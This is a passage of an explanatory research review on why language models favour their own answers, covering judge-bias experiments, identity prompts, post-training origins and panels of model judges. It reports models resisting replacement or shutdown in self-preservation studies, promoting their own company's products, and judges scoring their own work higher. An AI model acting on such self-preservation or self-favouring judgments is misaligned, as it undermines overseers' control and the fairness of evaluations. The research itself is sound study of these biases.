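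The same ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged all the selections without knowing who had made them. They rated each selection from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another, and whether the story was worth telling.

Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than the others' selections, but four of those differences could have been due to chance. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model clearly scored their own selections lower than the others'.

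Chae and colleagues then adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were. With all ten judges, an advantage of 0.18 points remained. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost everything the same marks, the advantage fell to 0.003. There is good reason to leave these two out, because a judge that gives nearly every selection a 6 will seem to favour itself if the other judges mark its selections down.

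However, the conclusion that blind self-preference disappears holds only for the average. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let the degree of bias differ between them, the estimate was again 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.44. That interval is compatible with either no shared bias or a sizeable one. The judges also varied considerably, so some may favour their own selections while others mark theirs down.

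Chae and colleagues also argue that this result counts against familiarity, because each model's own selections should look familiar to it. About half the time, a simple classifier did identify which of the ten models had made a selection. But some models' selections followed only a faint pattern. On average, two selections by Mistral Large 3 shared fewer than three of their 20 elements, when chance alone would give two, while two by GPT-5.5 shared eleven or twelve. The researchers did not measure perplexity, and every model selected sentences from the same list. So the experiment shows that these judges don't reliably prefer their own picks, but it provides little evidence about whether they prefer their own prose.

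In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues added labels. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections that the judge had scored almost equally, with one selection in each pair made by the judge and the other by another model. They then showed the judge one selection at a time, in a prompt that attributed it to either the judge ("your own selection") or "another language model". Half of the labels were false. The average scores were as follows.

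| Who made the selection | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by a little over 0.4 points, and the real author made no measurable difference. The pairs were chosen to have equal scores, so the real author was unlikely to matter much, but this doesn't explain the label's effect. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label than under the second.

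Compared with their scores for unlabelled work, six judges gave higher scores to work labelled "your own selection" and lower scores to work labelled "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the scores of work labelled as theirs, while GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 seems to have a bias against other models more than a bias towards its own work. An experimenter could test this by attributing some selections to a human novelist, which might leave GPT-5.5's scores unchanged or even raise them.

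The effect also appeared with ordinary text. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, which another model rewrote to even out their style, and the judges scored them from 1 to 10. Compared with the label for another model, the label "your own" raised novelty scores by 0.24 points, excitement scores by 0.21 and overall scores by 0.20. But it lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so the judges weren't simply inflating every score for work labeled as their own.

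### Is the label like a mug?

The label in the KAIST experiment is false half the time, and it is as arbitrary as the seating that decided which students got a mug. Even so, the experiment is more like the human experiments on memory than the ones on ownership.

The label identifies the judge as the one that made the selection, whereas nobody told the students that they had chosen or made their mugs. Henkel and Mather's false reminders are a closer match because, like the false labels, they worked about as well as true ones. The mug comparison is also weaker because ownership reliably raised people's prices but not their ratings, and the KAIST judges gave ratings.

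A reasonable inference could produce the same pattern. Someone who trusts their own judgment has reason to expect more from a choice they made than from one made by an unknown model. People seem to reason this way about options that somebody else picked in their interest. The same inference may explain Gemma's results in the latitude experiment.

An experimenter could separate ownership from authorship by telling the judge that a random draw had assigned it the selection. If the score still rose, assignment alone would be enough to raise it, just as being given a mug is enough to raise the price people put on it. Experiments suggest that assignment may not be enough for models, because they put a lower price on a mug when told they owned it, although the models tested were smaller and weaker.

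### A name as a label

A model that knows its own name can also use it to recognize what belongs to it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) discovered this by accident in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. Lehr and Banaji had also worked on the experiment with essays about Putin. In this study, the researchers gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love", "peace" and "war", and asked them to write one of two names after each, for example "GPT" or "Gemini". A model with no preference would match its own name with pleasant words, and the rival's with unpleasant ones, half the time.

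On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 87% to 98% of the words. But when the researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o through the API, the interface programmers use, the figures were 51% and 53%, no different from chance.

The likely reason is the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation. On the website, it apparently begins by stating that the model is ChatGPT, while the API adds no such line. Without that line, GPT-4o identified itself so unreliably that it answered Claude 2.0 when asked which version of Claude it was.

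The researchers could give a model any identity in one line. They told GPT-4o through the API either that it was ChatGPT or that it was the rival named in the test, and did the same with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows how often each model matched words in favour of its real name.

| Model and rival | Told its real identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
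| GPT-4o, against Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |

In three of the four comparisons the preference reversed, and in the fourth it vanished. The models' training was the same in both columns, so it can't explain the difference. The rival's reputation can't explain it either, because the effect also appeared with "Kingo", a model the researchers invented. Models told they were Kingo even preferred the made-up company that had supposedly trained them. Mentioning a name was not enough to produce the effect, since the instruction "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened the preference for the other model.

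These large effects don't show that the preference is strong, because the models had to choose one of two names for every word, and even a slight leaning could decide nearly every choice, as in Knetsch's swaps of mugs and chocolate. When the models rated something with more content, the name mattered less. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot at 4.77 out of 7 if GPT powered it and 4.61 if Gemini did. When told it was Gemini, it rated the GPT version at 4.57 and the Gemini version at 5.12. In 20 of 24 such comparisons, which involved job candidates, security software and chatbots, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity.

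Lehr and colleagues argue that the models are not just playing a role, partly because an instruction to be unbiased hardly changed the results. But a model can play the role of ChatGPT while trying to sound fair. A better argument is that models given no name still matched words like "me" with pleasant words and "not me" or "them" with unpleasant ones. However, "not me" contains a negation and "them" often refers to outsiders in human writing, so a model could have learned these associations from people's texts without having any attitude towards itself. In either case, the models prefer whatever the prompt presents as "you".

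Roles can have a similar effect. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models decide whether to replace one AI system with another. Given identical data, they often recommend keeping the current system when told that they are that system, and replacing it when told that they are the proposed replacement.

A model's preference for a name could affect what customers buy. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to recommend AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics, and compared their rankings with the products' benchmark scores. On average, the models ranked their own company's products 0.2 places higher than the scores justified, and OpenAI's models showed the strongest tendency. A company's models may also have learned more about its own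 products, and there are good reasons besides benchmark scores to recommend a product, so shared identity may not be the cause.

### Which results really conflict?

The experiments on triggers changed different things, and their results look less consistent side by side.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (*Beyond the Surface*) | Style of both answers | Most of the content | Measured bias fell by more than half in two Llama models |
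| Żatuchin | Which model wrote the description | The item and the human-written rival | No detectable preference for the judge's own text |
| Chae and colleagues, without labels | Who made the selection | The list of sentences | No clear average preference after controls |
| Chae and colleagues, with labels | Stated author | The selection | About 0.4 points higher on a 7-point scale for "your own" |
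| Lehr and colleagues | Name given to the judge | The model and the task | Preference mostly followed the assigned name |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Stated source of a visible answer | The answer | Preference vanished when another model got the credit |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Turn in which the answer appeared | The answer | More confidence when it was in the model's turn |
| Khullar and colleagues | Turn, and separately a statement of authorship | The patch | The turn mattered much more than the statement |
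| Ansari and colleagues | Whether the judges saw the models' names | The medical answers | Preference slightly weaker with names |

The conflicting findings on blind judging can probably be reconciled. Ansari and colleagues found a clear preference without labels, but their judges read full medical answers, which reflect each model's style, knowledge and idea of good advice. The story selections had no style and could not be factually wrong. They reflected what each model considered useful, but the judges scored other qualities. Kimi K2.6, for instance, rated its own selections 2.28 points higher than the others' for coherence and 1.04 points lower for originality.

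The results on names can also be partly reconciled. Naming the model that wrote an answer helps a judge favour itself only if the judge can identify itself as that model, and Lehr and colleagues showed that some models can't do this without being told. A name also carries a reputation. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment by Saraf and others in which judges gave higher scores to texts labelled as Claude's and lower scores to texts labelled as Gemini's, so Gemini seemed to mark itself down. In the word test, GPT-4o favoured Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman even after learning that it was ChatGPT. In the medical study, the effect of seeing a respected rival's name may therefore have outweighed the effect of a judge seeing its own. Nobody has tested this, but using only the labels "yours" and "another model's" avoids the problem.

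The conflicting results on authorship labels are harder to explain. A few words about authorship changed the scores given to story selections and removed Gemma's tendency to stick to its latitude answers, yet a similar statement had little effect when models graded code. One possible reason is that code can be checked. Whether a story is worth telling is a matter of taste, and Gemma was often unsure of the latitudes, so in both cases the models had reason to use other clues, such as the label. The models grading code could tell good patches from bad almost perfectly in a fresh context, so they had little need for a label. The measure used for code, AUROC, may also hide some of the effect, because it depends only on the order of the grades and would not change if a label raised every grade by the same amount.

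But putting the patch in the model's own turn made the grades less accurate, which would be unexpected if the label had little effect only because the judge could already see which patches were good. The turn must therefore do more than identify who wrote the patch. Post-training may teach models to continue and stand by text in their own turns, but to treat a statement in a user's message as only a claim. St. Amand and colleagues' results fit this idea. Models were generally worse at picking out their own text when the candidates appeared in model turns, perhaps because the format marked the other model's text as theirs too.

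The results on turns also conflict. Placing an answer in the model's own turn raised its confidence even in multiple-choice answers it would never have given, but placing another model's patch there made no difference to the grade. A patch shows much more style than a multiple-choice answer, so a model might detect that a patch in its own turn isn't its own. If so, the effect of the turn depends on the style, and experiments that change only one of them will get different results on different tasks. To settle this, an experimenter would have to vary the style, label and turn independently for the same set of answers, once on a task with an answer key and once on a task that is purely a matter of taste.

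## Where does the comparison between people and models fail?

Psychologists and economists have proposed causes for the human biases including discomfort at inconsistency, loss aversion, partly reconstructed memories, protection of one's self-image, and effort spent. A model could favour its own answers even if none of these applied to it.

### The human causes, one at a time

There is some evidence that people feel the discomfort that dissonance theory requires. Lehr and colleagues cite an experiment by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper in which people took a pill and then wrote an essay against their own view. Those who believed the pill would make them tense changed their attitudes less, presumably because they blamed the pill for how they felt. An equivalent test for a model would be to find internal activity that rises with conflict, remove it, and see whether the bias disappears too.

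In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) placed a "yes" or "no" in a model's own turn as its answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this changed its answer to another, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. In each of 22 open models, a single pattern of internal activity accounted for most of this effect. Erasing the pattern left at most 17% of the effect. In the models with post-training, erasing a random pattern left at least 75%. But the pattern is more like a record that the answer was yes than like discomfort over conflicting answers, because it appears as soon as the model processes its first answer, before there is a second question for that answer to conflict with.

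A prompt can give a model the starting point that loss aversion needs, but recent models show little loss aversion in their choices. They also don't seem to have learned it in pretraining and lost it in post-training. Marks and Vollberg also tested a base model, which has had no post-training, and it rated the pleasure of winning £5 at about 41 out of 50 and the displeasure of losing £5 at only about 32. They treat this result as preliminary. It also concerns ratings, and in the two models they studied most closely, ratings generally predicted choices no better than the sums of money did.

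A model in a single conversation has little opportunity to misremember its options, because the descriptions are still in its context. Agents that work for days are better subjects for studying such errors. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) notes that memory stored outside the model can keep an agent's individual experiences and decisions. Suppose an agent's notes record that it chose a supplier but not what the rival offered. If someone asks about the rival's delivery times, the agent may fill in the answer much as Henkel and Mather's students did. An experimenter could test this by deleting everything except the note, then changing the supplier named in it.

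Some versions of dissonance theory centre on self-image. Lehr and colleagues describe one in which people are troubled by acts that don't fit their idea of themselves, and another in which they defend their sense of integrity. For either to apply, a model would need some representation of itself as competent or good, and its judgments would have to shift to protect it. The preference for an assigned name fits this loosely, but many models readily drop a correct answer when somebody objects, whereas a person protecting her image as an expert would hold on to it. Research on self-affirmation suggests a sharper test, because people who first reflect on something they value have less need to justify themselves. If a model graded its own failed patch more accurately after describing its successes, self-image would be a more plausible cause.

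Valuing something more because it took effort may require less of a self. Lehr and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats placed greater value on rewards that had taken more effort to get. The effort was a burden for the rats, though. A long answer uses more electricity than a short one, but it doesn't tire the model, and nothing obvious makes the model treat the extra work as a burden in its later judgments.

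The closest evidence is about persistence. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game in which players choose one kind of sea animal and try to fill a net with it. GPT-5 stuck with its chosen animal more than people did, and filled fewer nets as a result. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like people, but most models didn't. A model can stick with a goal without valuing it more, because a half-full net is a good reason to continue. An experimenter could isolate the effect of effort by showing a model the same solution after one attempt or after ten failed ones, and asking it to grade the solution.

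### Imitation or post-training?

A model might instead copy the biases in human text. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave GPT-4o the abstract of one of three papers on human loss aversion, then offered it gambles. It weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after an abstract that put the human figure at 1.96, and 1.04 times after one that put it at 1.07. This may be partly because the prompt told the model to use only the information provided. But in another experiment without that instruction, GPT-4o and a Qwen model also followed invented reports of how people had gambled, and did so about as closely when the report covered 43 people as when it covered 10,583.

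This shows that models copy a bias from text in the prompt, but it is weaker evidence that they learn one from their training data. With no abstract in the prompt, GPT-4o's figure was only 1.09, although its training data must have contained a great deal about loss aversion.

The other obvious possible cause is post-training, which may teach a model to stand by what the assistant has said. Comparing models before and after post-training should separate the two causes, but the results depend on what researchers measure.

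Pretraining and instruction tuning both affect cognitive biases in general. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that three biases were stronger in models that had learned to follow instructions. For *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each separately on its own instruction data and on the other's. Across 32 biases, the resulting models resembled others with the same pretraining more than others with the same instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03, so even the better grouping was loose.

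One of the 32 biases was the tendency to accept a logical argument because its conclusion is believable. OLMo scored 0.04 before instruction training and −0.32 after it, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Most of the models kept the same direction of bias when the researchers swapped the instruction data. Pretraining therefore seems to have set the direction, even though the bias hardly showed until instruction training. The two base models also differ in design, and the comparison counts that difference as part of pretraining.

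The evidence is less consistent on whether models learn to yield to other people's views during post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that four of five base models followed misleading cues only 0.2% to 4% as often as their post-trained versions. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) planted a moral verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", in the assistant's turn and had a user object. In most of the 30 series of models they followed, the models usually gave way even before post-training began. Post-training then made them more yielding in some series and less in others.

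The two studies measured yielding differently, but Huang and Cai's results also suggest that the label "before post-training" can be misleading. In OLMo-3 7B, yielding more than doubled when the developers mixed instructions into the later part of pretraining. Such a base model has already been trained on examples of assistant behavior, so we can't use it to tell what a model would learn from ordinary human writing alone.

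Huang and Cai also found that when the user made a neutral remark instead of objecting, OLMo-3 7B at the end of its first stage of pretraining went against the planted verdict 46% of the time. A model that ignored the verdict would do so 50% of the time, so text in the assistant's turn barely influenced it. This is one checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of one model, and it may have been bad at the task. However, Armstrong found that earlier answers influenced later ones in three other base models.

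Armstrong compared those three with their post-trained versions and found that post-training changed how the models used their earlier answers, but not always towards agreement. This counts against a simple drive for consistency. In the base models, strengthening the internal "yes" pushed the next answer towards "no" for at most 21% of questions. After post-training, this happened for 14% to 49% of questions, and in a later version of one of the models for 96%. In that later version, the system prompt alone could reverse the effect.

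The case that post-training causes a bias is strongest where the bias depends on a model telling its own text from others'. According to *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), the base version of Llama 3 could barely distinguish its own text from human writing, while the chat version could. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) followed OLMo-3 32B through its training and measured how uncertain it was about the next token while reading. The base model was no more certain when reading its own text than when reading other models'. A difference appeared after developers trained it on example conversations, at first only for text in the assistant's turn.

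A model can prefer its own text without recognising the text as its own. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues found self-preference before and after post-training, and it was no greater after. But guessing inflates their measure, perhaps most in the less capable base models.

Pretraining may plausibly give a model its preferences, while post-training teaches it to distinguish its own turns from everyone else's. If so, a base model might overrate text in its own style, but labeling a latitude as the model's own answer should not make the model favor it. Running Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on one model before and after post-training would test this, preferably with a base model whose training data contained no assistant conversations.

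### When it is reasonable to trust one's own choice

Several researchers argue that the human biases are partly sensible. Kumaran and colleagues draw on a theory by Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw (2017), in which people use their own choices as clues to the evidence that led to them. Suppose a woman compares two flats carefully, picks one, and a year later remembers only which she picked. Her choice is then her only evidence about which flat was better. If she chooses the better flat 80% of the time, she should be 80% confident that she did so here.

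Someone who has chosen a flat makes a mistake if she still remembers all the evidence and counts her choice as an extra point in the flat's favour. Gemma seems to have made this mistake when answering questions about latitudes. Its first answer came straight from knowledge that it still had when it answered again, so seeing that answer should not have raised its confidence. But if a model reasons at length before answering and the software then deletes the reasoning, the answer carries information that is no longer in the context, and it would be reasonable for the model to trust it more. This account predicts that a visible answer should count for more when the model knows it came from long reasoning that has been deleted, and should add nothing when the model can still read the reasoning.

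Fiery Cushman made a related argument in 2020 that rationalisation can be useful. People often act from habit, instinct or custom, then invent reasons that would have made the act sensible. Cushman argued that this can help them because habits and customs contain information that they never worked out themselves. A man who soaks a certain bean overnight because his mother did may decide that the bean is harmful unsoaked. He didn't soak it for that reason, but the belief may be true and could help him with other beans.

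A model could gain something similar by explaining an answer it gave without reasoning, since the answer may reflect knowledge it had not put into words. But this works only if the choice contains information. Shkolnikov's models explained a random pick as readily as if they had made it for a reason, and adopting such reasons would only add false beliefs.

The third account concerns learning. In studies by Germain Lefebvre, Valérian Chambon, Stefano Palminteri and others, people who choose between options learn more from good results than from bad ones. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, looked for this in Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model. It played pairs of slot machines that paid 50 cents or nothing, with a list of past results in the prompt. To analyse its choices, they used a standard formula for how an estimate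 changes after each result:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (result − old estimate).

The learning rate, *α*, measures how far the estimate moves towards the latest result. The researchers fitted one rate for results better than expected and another for results worse than expected, and the best fits were 0.87 and 0.10. If Claude expected 25 cents from a machine, a win would raise the estimate to about 47 cents, but a loss would lower it only to 22.5. People showed the same asymmetry, but less strongly.

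Two further experiments closely match the human findings. When the prompt reported what the machine Claude had not chosen would have paid, Claude learned more from bad news about that machine than from good news. When the prompt said that "someone else" had played, Claude learned equally from good and bad news, so the bias depended on who had chosen, as it does in people.

Schubert and colleagues then trained small networks from scratch to win as much as possible in such games. These networks had never read human text, but they developed all three patterns and outscored both Claude and people. Overrating a good machine can help a player, because it stops them from abandoning the machine after an unlucky loss. The networks' results are the best evidence that these patterns could have the same cause in people and models. A learner can favour its own choices because doing so earns more reward,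 even if it has no discomfort or self-image.

However, the learning rates come from fitting a formula to choices, and a simple habit of repeating oneself could produce the same fit. A player who tends to stay put will seem to ignore bad results from her own machine and good results from the other, while a stranger's plays would give her no habit to repeat. Some models have such a habit. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), two options paid equally often. People divided their choices about evenly on average, while models could turn a slight preference for one position into a persistent one. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) also warns against reading too much into similar choices. Its models matched people's overall choice rates, but mainly because, unlike people, they relied heavily on the most recent results.

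### Which self?

The woman who chose a car also remembers choosing it, answers to her name and has to drive it. Her body and memory keep these roles together, so psychologists seldom need to say which role they mean by "self".

A model's "self" could mean any of several separate things: a single conversation, the weights (the numbers fixed in training), a name such as ChatGPT, or a family of models from one company. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* adds that one model can play many characters, that two agents with the same character can build up different memories, and that an agent can keep its memories when its owner replaces the underlying model.

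Researchers have tested several of these selves under one label. The latitude experiment tested an answer given earlier in the same conversation, and the word test used a name. In the medical rankings, most of the preference extended to the judge's whole model family. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that when a model recognises its own text, it is recognising the Assistant, the character that post-training mainly shapes. The less another character resembled the Assistant in the model's internal activity, the less often the model claimed that character's text as its own. If this is right, a model playing a pirate might deny writing what it wrote a minute earlier as the Assistant, even though its weights had not changed.

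Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers depend on how "I" is defined for it. They trained five open models separately on each of five definitions, using 1,200 short exchanges per definition. The exchanges described what the model was and what would end it, but expressed no wishes or values. They then asked the models whether they would approve a plan to end whatever "I" had been defined as, and whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the same self.

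| What "I" referred to | Rise in refusals to end it, in percentage points | Said that an identical copy was itself |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 45 | 70% |
| This running process and its context | 52 | 0% |
| The model family | 27 | 39% |
| The goal | 8 | 80% |
| The preferences | 24 | 83% |

Before this training, the models referred to the copy as themselves less than 1% of the time. Models that identified with their weights objected to the deletion of those weights, but mostly accepted a shutdown if an identical copy would take over the work.

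The exchanges contained no instructions for the models to protect themselves, so the models probably drew on something they had learned earlier. Human writing is full of selves that want to continue existing, and a model may only need to learn what "self" refers to in its own case. Self-preference could work the same way. If so, a model that identifies with its weights should favour an answer from another copy of itself, while one that identifies with the running process should treat that answer as someone else's. Giving Hao and Ho's models answers with authorship labels would test this.

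### A functional self, or only similar output?

The claim that models have a functional self is that something in them separates "mine" from "not mine" and that this affects their judgments. It doesn't require models to feel anything. The best support comes from experiments that keep the content fixed and change only whose it is. Gemma stopped favoring a latitude answer when it was attributed to another model, and a slot machine's results affected judgments differently when someone else had played. Hao and Ho also found that changing what "I" refers to can change decisions not mentioned in training. People's bias also depends on what they believe they chose, even when the belief is false, so the human effect may not need a much richer self than the one claimed for models.

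The opposing view is that these are all features of text. Stories and conversations have speakers, so a model that predicts them well must keep track of who said what. It would give each speaker consistent opinions without being any of them, as a novelist does. This explains why one line in a system prompt can turn a preference for ChatGPT into a preference for Gemini, and why ratings of Putin shifted even when the user wrote the essay. It also explains why the effects are less consistent than one would expect of a single self. Models defend an answer in one test and abandon it at the first objection in another. Models that raise the score of "your own selection" may also come from the same families as models that undervalue a mug they own.

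But keeping track of speakers is a process inside the model, and it could be what separates "mine" from "not mine". The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether one such process produces many biases or each bias has a separate source. *Inspection and Control* describes a pattern of internal activity in the chat version of Llama 3 8B that is linked to recognising its own text. An experimenter could erase that pattern and check whether the model still sticks to its visible answers, favours its assigned name and overrates its own code. If all three biases weakened together, it would be reasonable to describe the model as having a functional self. If none or only one of them weakened, "self" would be a loose label for several separate biases.

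## Does it help to have someone else do the judging?

A bank manager who approved a loan that is now going bad can admit the loss or keep hoping for repayment. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, used nine years of data from 132 California banks to test whether a change of managers makes banks more willing to admit such losses. After senior managers left, banks tended to set aside more money for expected loan losses and write off more bad loans. Neither action predicted departures, so the banks don't seem to have replaced managers because the losses had come to light.

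A new strategy, for example, might still lead a bank to change both its managers and its lending policy. Tantri (2025), in *The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis*, avoided this problem by studying government-controlled banks in India, where chief executives have to retire at a fixed age. Banks whose chief changed during a crisis were less likely to bail out insolvent borrowers.

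But the new managers may not have judged the loans more fairly. A newcomer can blame the losses on a predecessor, and Tantri attributes the result to the new chief's weaker incentive to rescue old borrowers. Newcomers also know less. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (2018) argues that a bank's risks change quickly and are hard to see, so a new chief may change its policies to cope with what he doesn't know.

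Even expecting someone else to take over can help. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, studied a bank that regularly reassigned its loan officers to different borrowers. Officers who expected to be moved wrote more accurate reports, which included more bad news about borrowers' likelihood of repaying. An experimenter could try this on a model by telling it that a different model will check its grades.

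### Who can tell a good circus act?

Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, compared makers with other judges directly by asking 339 circus professionals to predict how well new acts would do with audiences. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, 177 of them were performers, 120 were managers and 42 were both. Each watched ten videos and estimated what proportion of the public would like each act, share the video and go to see the show. Berg checked these forecasts against the reactions of 13,248 members of the public, who each rated one video and could give part of a small cash bonus to its performers.

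Performers overestimated how well their own acts would do, but they predicted the success of other people's acts better than managers did. The managers did no better than laypeople, although most of them had once been performers themselves. They tended to undervalue unusual acts, some of which were among the biggest successes (Lee, 2016).

In a follow-up experiment, Berg randomly assigned people either to think up product ideas or to write criteria for judging them. Those who had thought up ideas were more likely to pick the best of four other products, which was also highly novel. So the best judge may be someone who does the same kind of work but didn't make the piece being judged.

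For models, this suggests using a different model as the judge, one that is good at the task itself. But a judge model that prefers familiar text might undervalue new ideas much as the managers did, whoever wrote the text.

### Judges from the same family

A different model from the same company is a convenient outside judge, but it may not be independent. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open models compared answers to 194 prompts. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments across all judges. No judge evaluated an answer it had written.

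The researchers changed the judge but kept the same family writing the answers. The table shows the share of comparisons each family won, and a contradictory verdict counts as half a win.

| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
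| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

A more obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers, would have counted differences in quality as bias. By that measure, the Qwen judge favors Qwen's answers by 16 points and the Yi judge seems to have no preference, but Qwen's answers were generally the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

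Much of the preference seems to be linked to familiarity. The researchers measured how well each judge could predict the opening of each answer. Converted to perplexity, where lower means more predictable, their averages are about 2 for answers from the judge's own family and about 4 for the others. After they adjusted for predictability, the estimated effect of a shared family shrank by 61%, though they warn that this isn't the share caused by familiarity. A family could also share standards that make its text both easier to predict and more appealing to its judges.

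The choice of judges affected results as well as scores. When one judge on a panel came from the same model family as a candidate, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. Family preference may not explain all of these differences, because the judges were unreliable in other ways. Swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict in 55.4% of cases. The models are also about two years old, and none came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

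In the medical rankings, most of the preference also extended to the judge's whole family. When comparing a Qwen model with a Llama model, it is therefore safer to use a judge from a third family than another Qwen or Llama model.

### How many opinions does a panel hold?

A mixed panel dilutes each judge's preference for itself. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers nearly three places higher than the seven other judges did. With all eight judges counted equally, this improved its average place only from 4.67 to 4.30, but that was enough to put it ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, at 4.39. Leaving out each model's vote on its own answers requires no further judging and reverses the order, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.47 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 4.67.

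A panel is less useful against mistakes that its members share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences are related, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

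Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. *r* is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. In the main test *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6.

The panel got 72.0% of the items right, but would have got about 94% right if its members had made the same kinds of errors independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, because the 100 people often disagreed among themselves.

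Kohli also found that the best single judge did about as well as the panel on one set of sentences and better on two others. But identifying the best judge requires an answer key. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the panel by 6.5 points on one set and trailed it by almost four on another, so someone who chose it based on the first set would have done worse on the second than with the panel. Kohli cites earlier work by Verga and others in which panels of smaller, varied models did better than a single large judge on six datasets.

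Adding many more judges helps little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same kinds of task and still got about two effective votes. They also compared how the panel's votes split with how people's votes split. If 60% of people choose one label and 40% another, a good panel should split about the same way. The 32 judges matched the split among people only about as well as a random sample of two to four people would.

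Choosing the panel's members carefully helped more. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. The new panels' errors were more varied, and their majority votes were 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, while the replacements ranked 15th or lower. The strongest judges had largely duplicated one another's judgments. But finding these swaps requires questions with known answers.

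### Hiding the author

Many journals hide authors' names from reviewers so that an author's reputation can't sway the verdict. This doesn't address authors' bias toward their own work, because they still know which work is theirs. People can judge their own work or choices without recognizing them only if they have forgotten what they did or been misled about it, as Henkel and Mather's students were by false reminders.

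With a model, the names are easy to hide, but hiding them may change little. Ansari and colleagues had their eight judges rank the answers to 200 medical questions twice, with and without the writers' names. The judges ranked their own answers 1.15 places higher than the other judges did when names were shown, and 1.24 places higher when they were hidden. Hiding names is still worth doing because a label such as "your own selection" can raise a score by itself. But it can't remove a judge's preference for text that reads like its own.

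The next step is to disguise the text. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried this with multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Two models each chose an option and explained why, and one of them then judged which answer was better. They were most interested in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. In these cases, a separate model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms.

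Even this small change made judges less likely to recognise their own answers and more likely to choose the correct one. Mistral Small's accuracy in these cases rose from 27% to 34%, and gpt-oss-20b's from 28% to 31%. The same changes had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, which suggests that the gains didn't come from the synonyms making the answers worse. People who compared 500 of the reworded answers with the originals also found no difference in quality.

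Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. If style causes the preference, this should have weakened it further. Instead, judges became better at picking out their own answer, and they preferred it more often when it was wrong.

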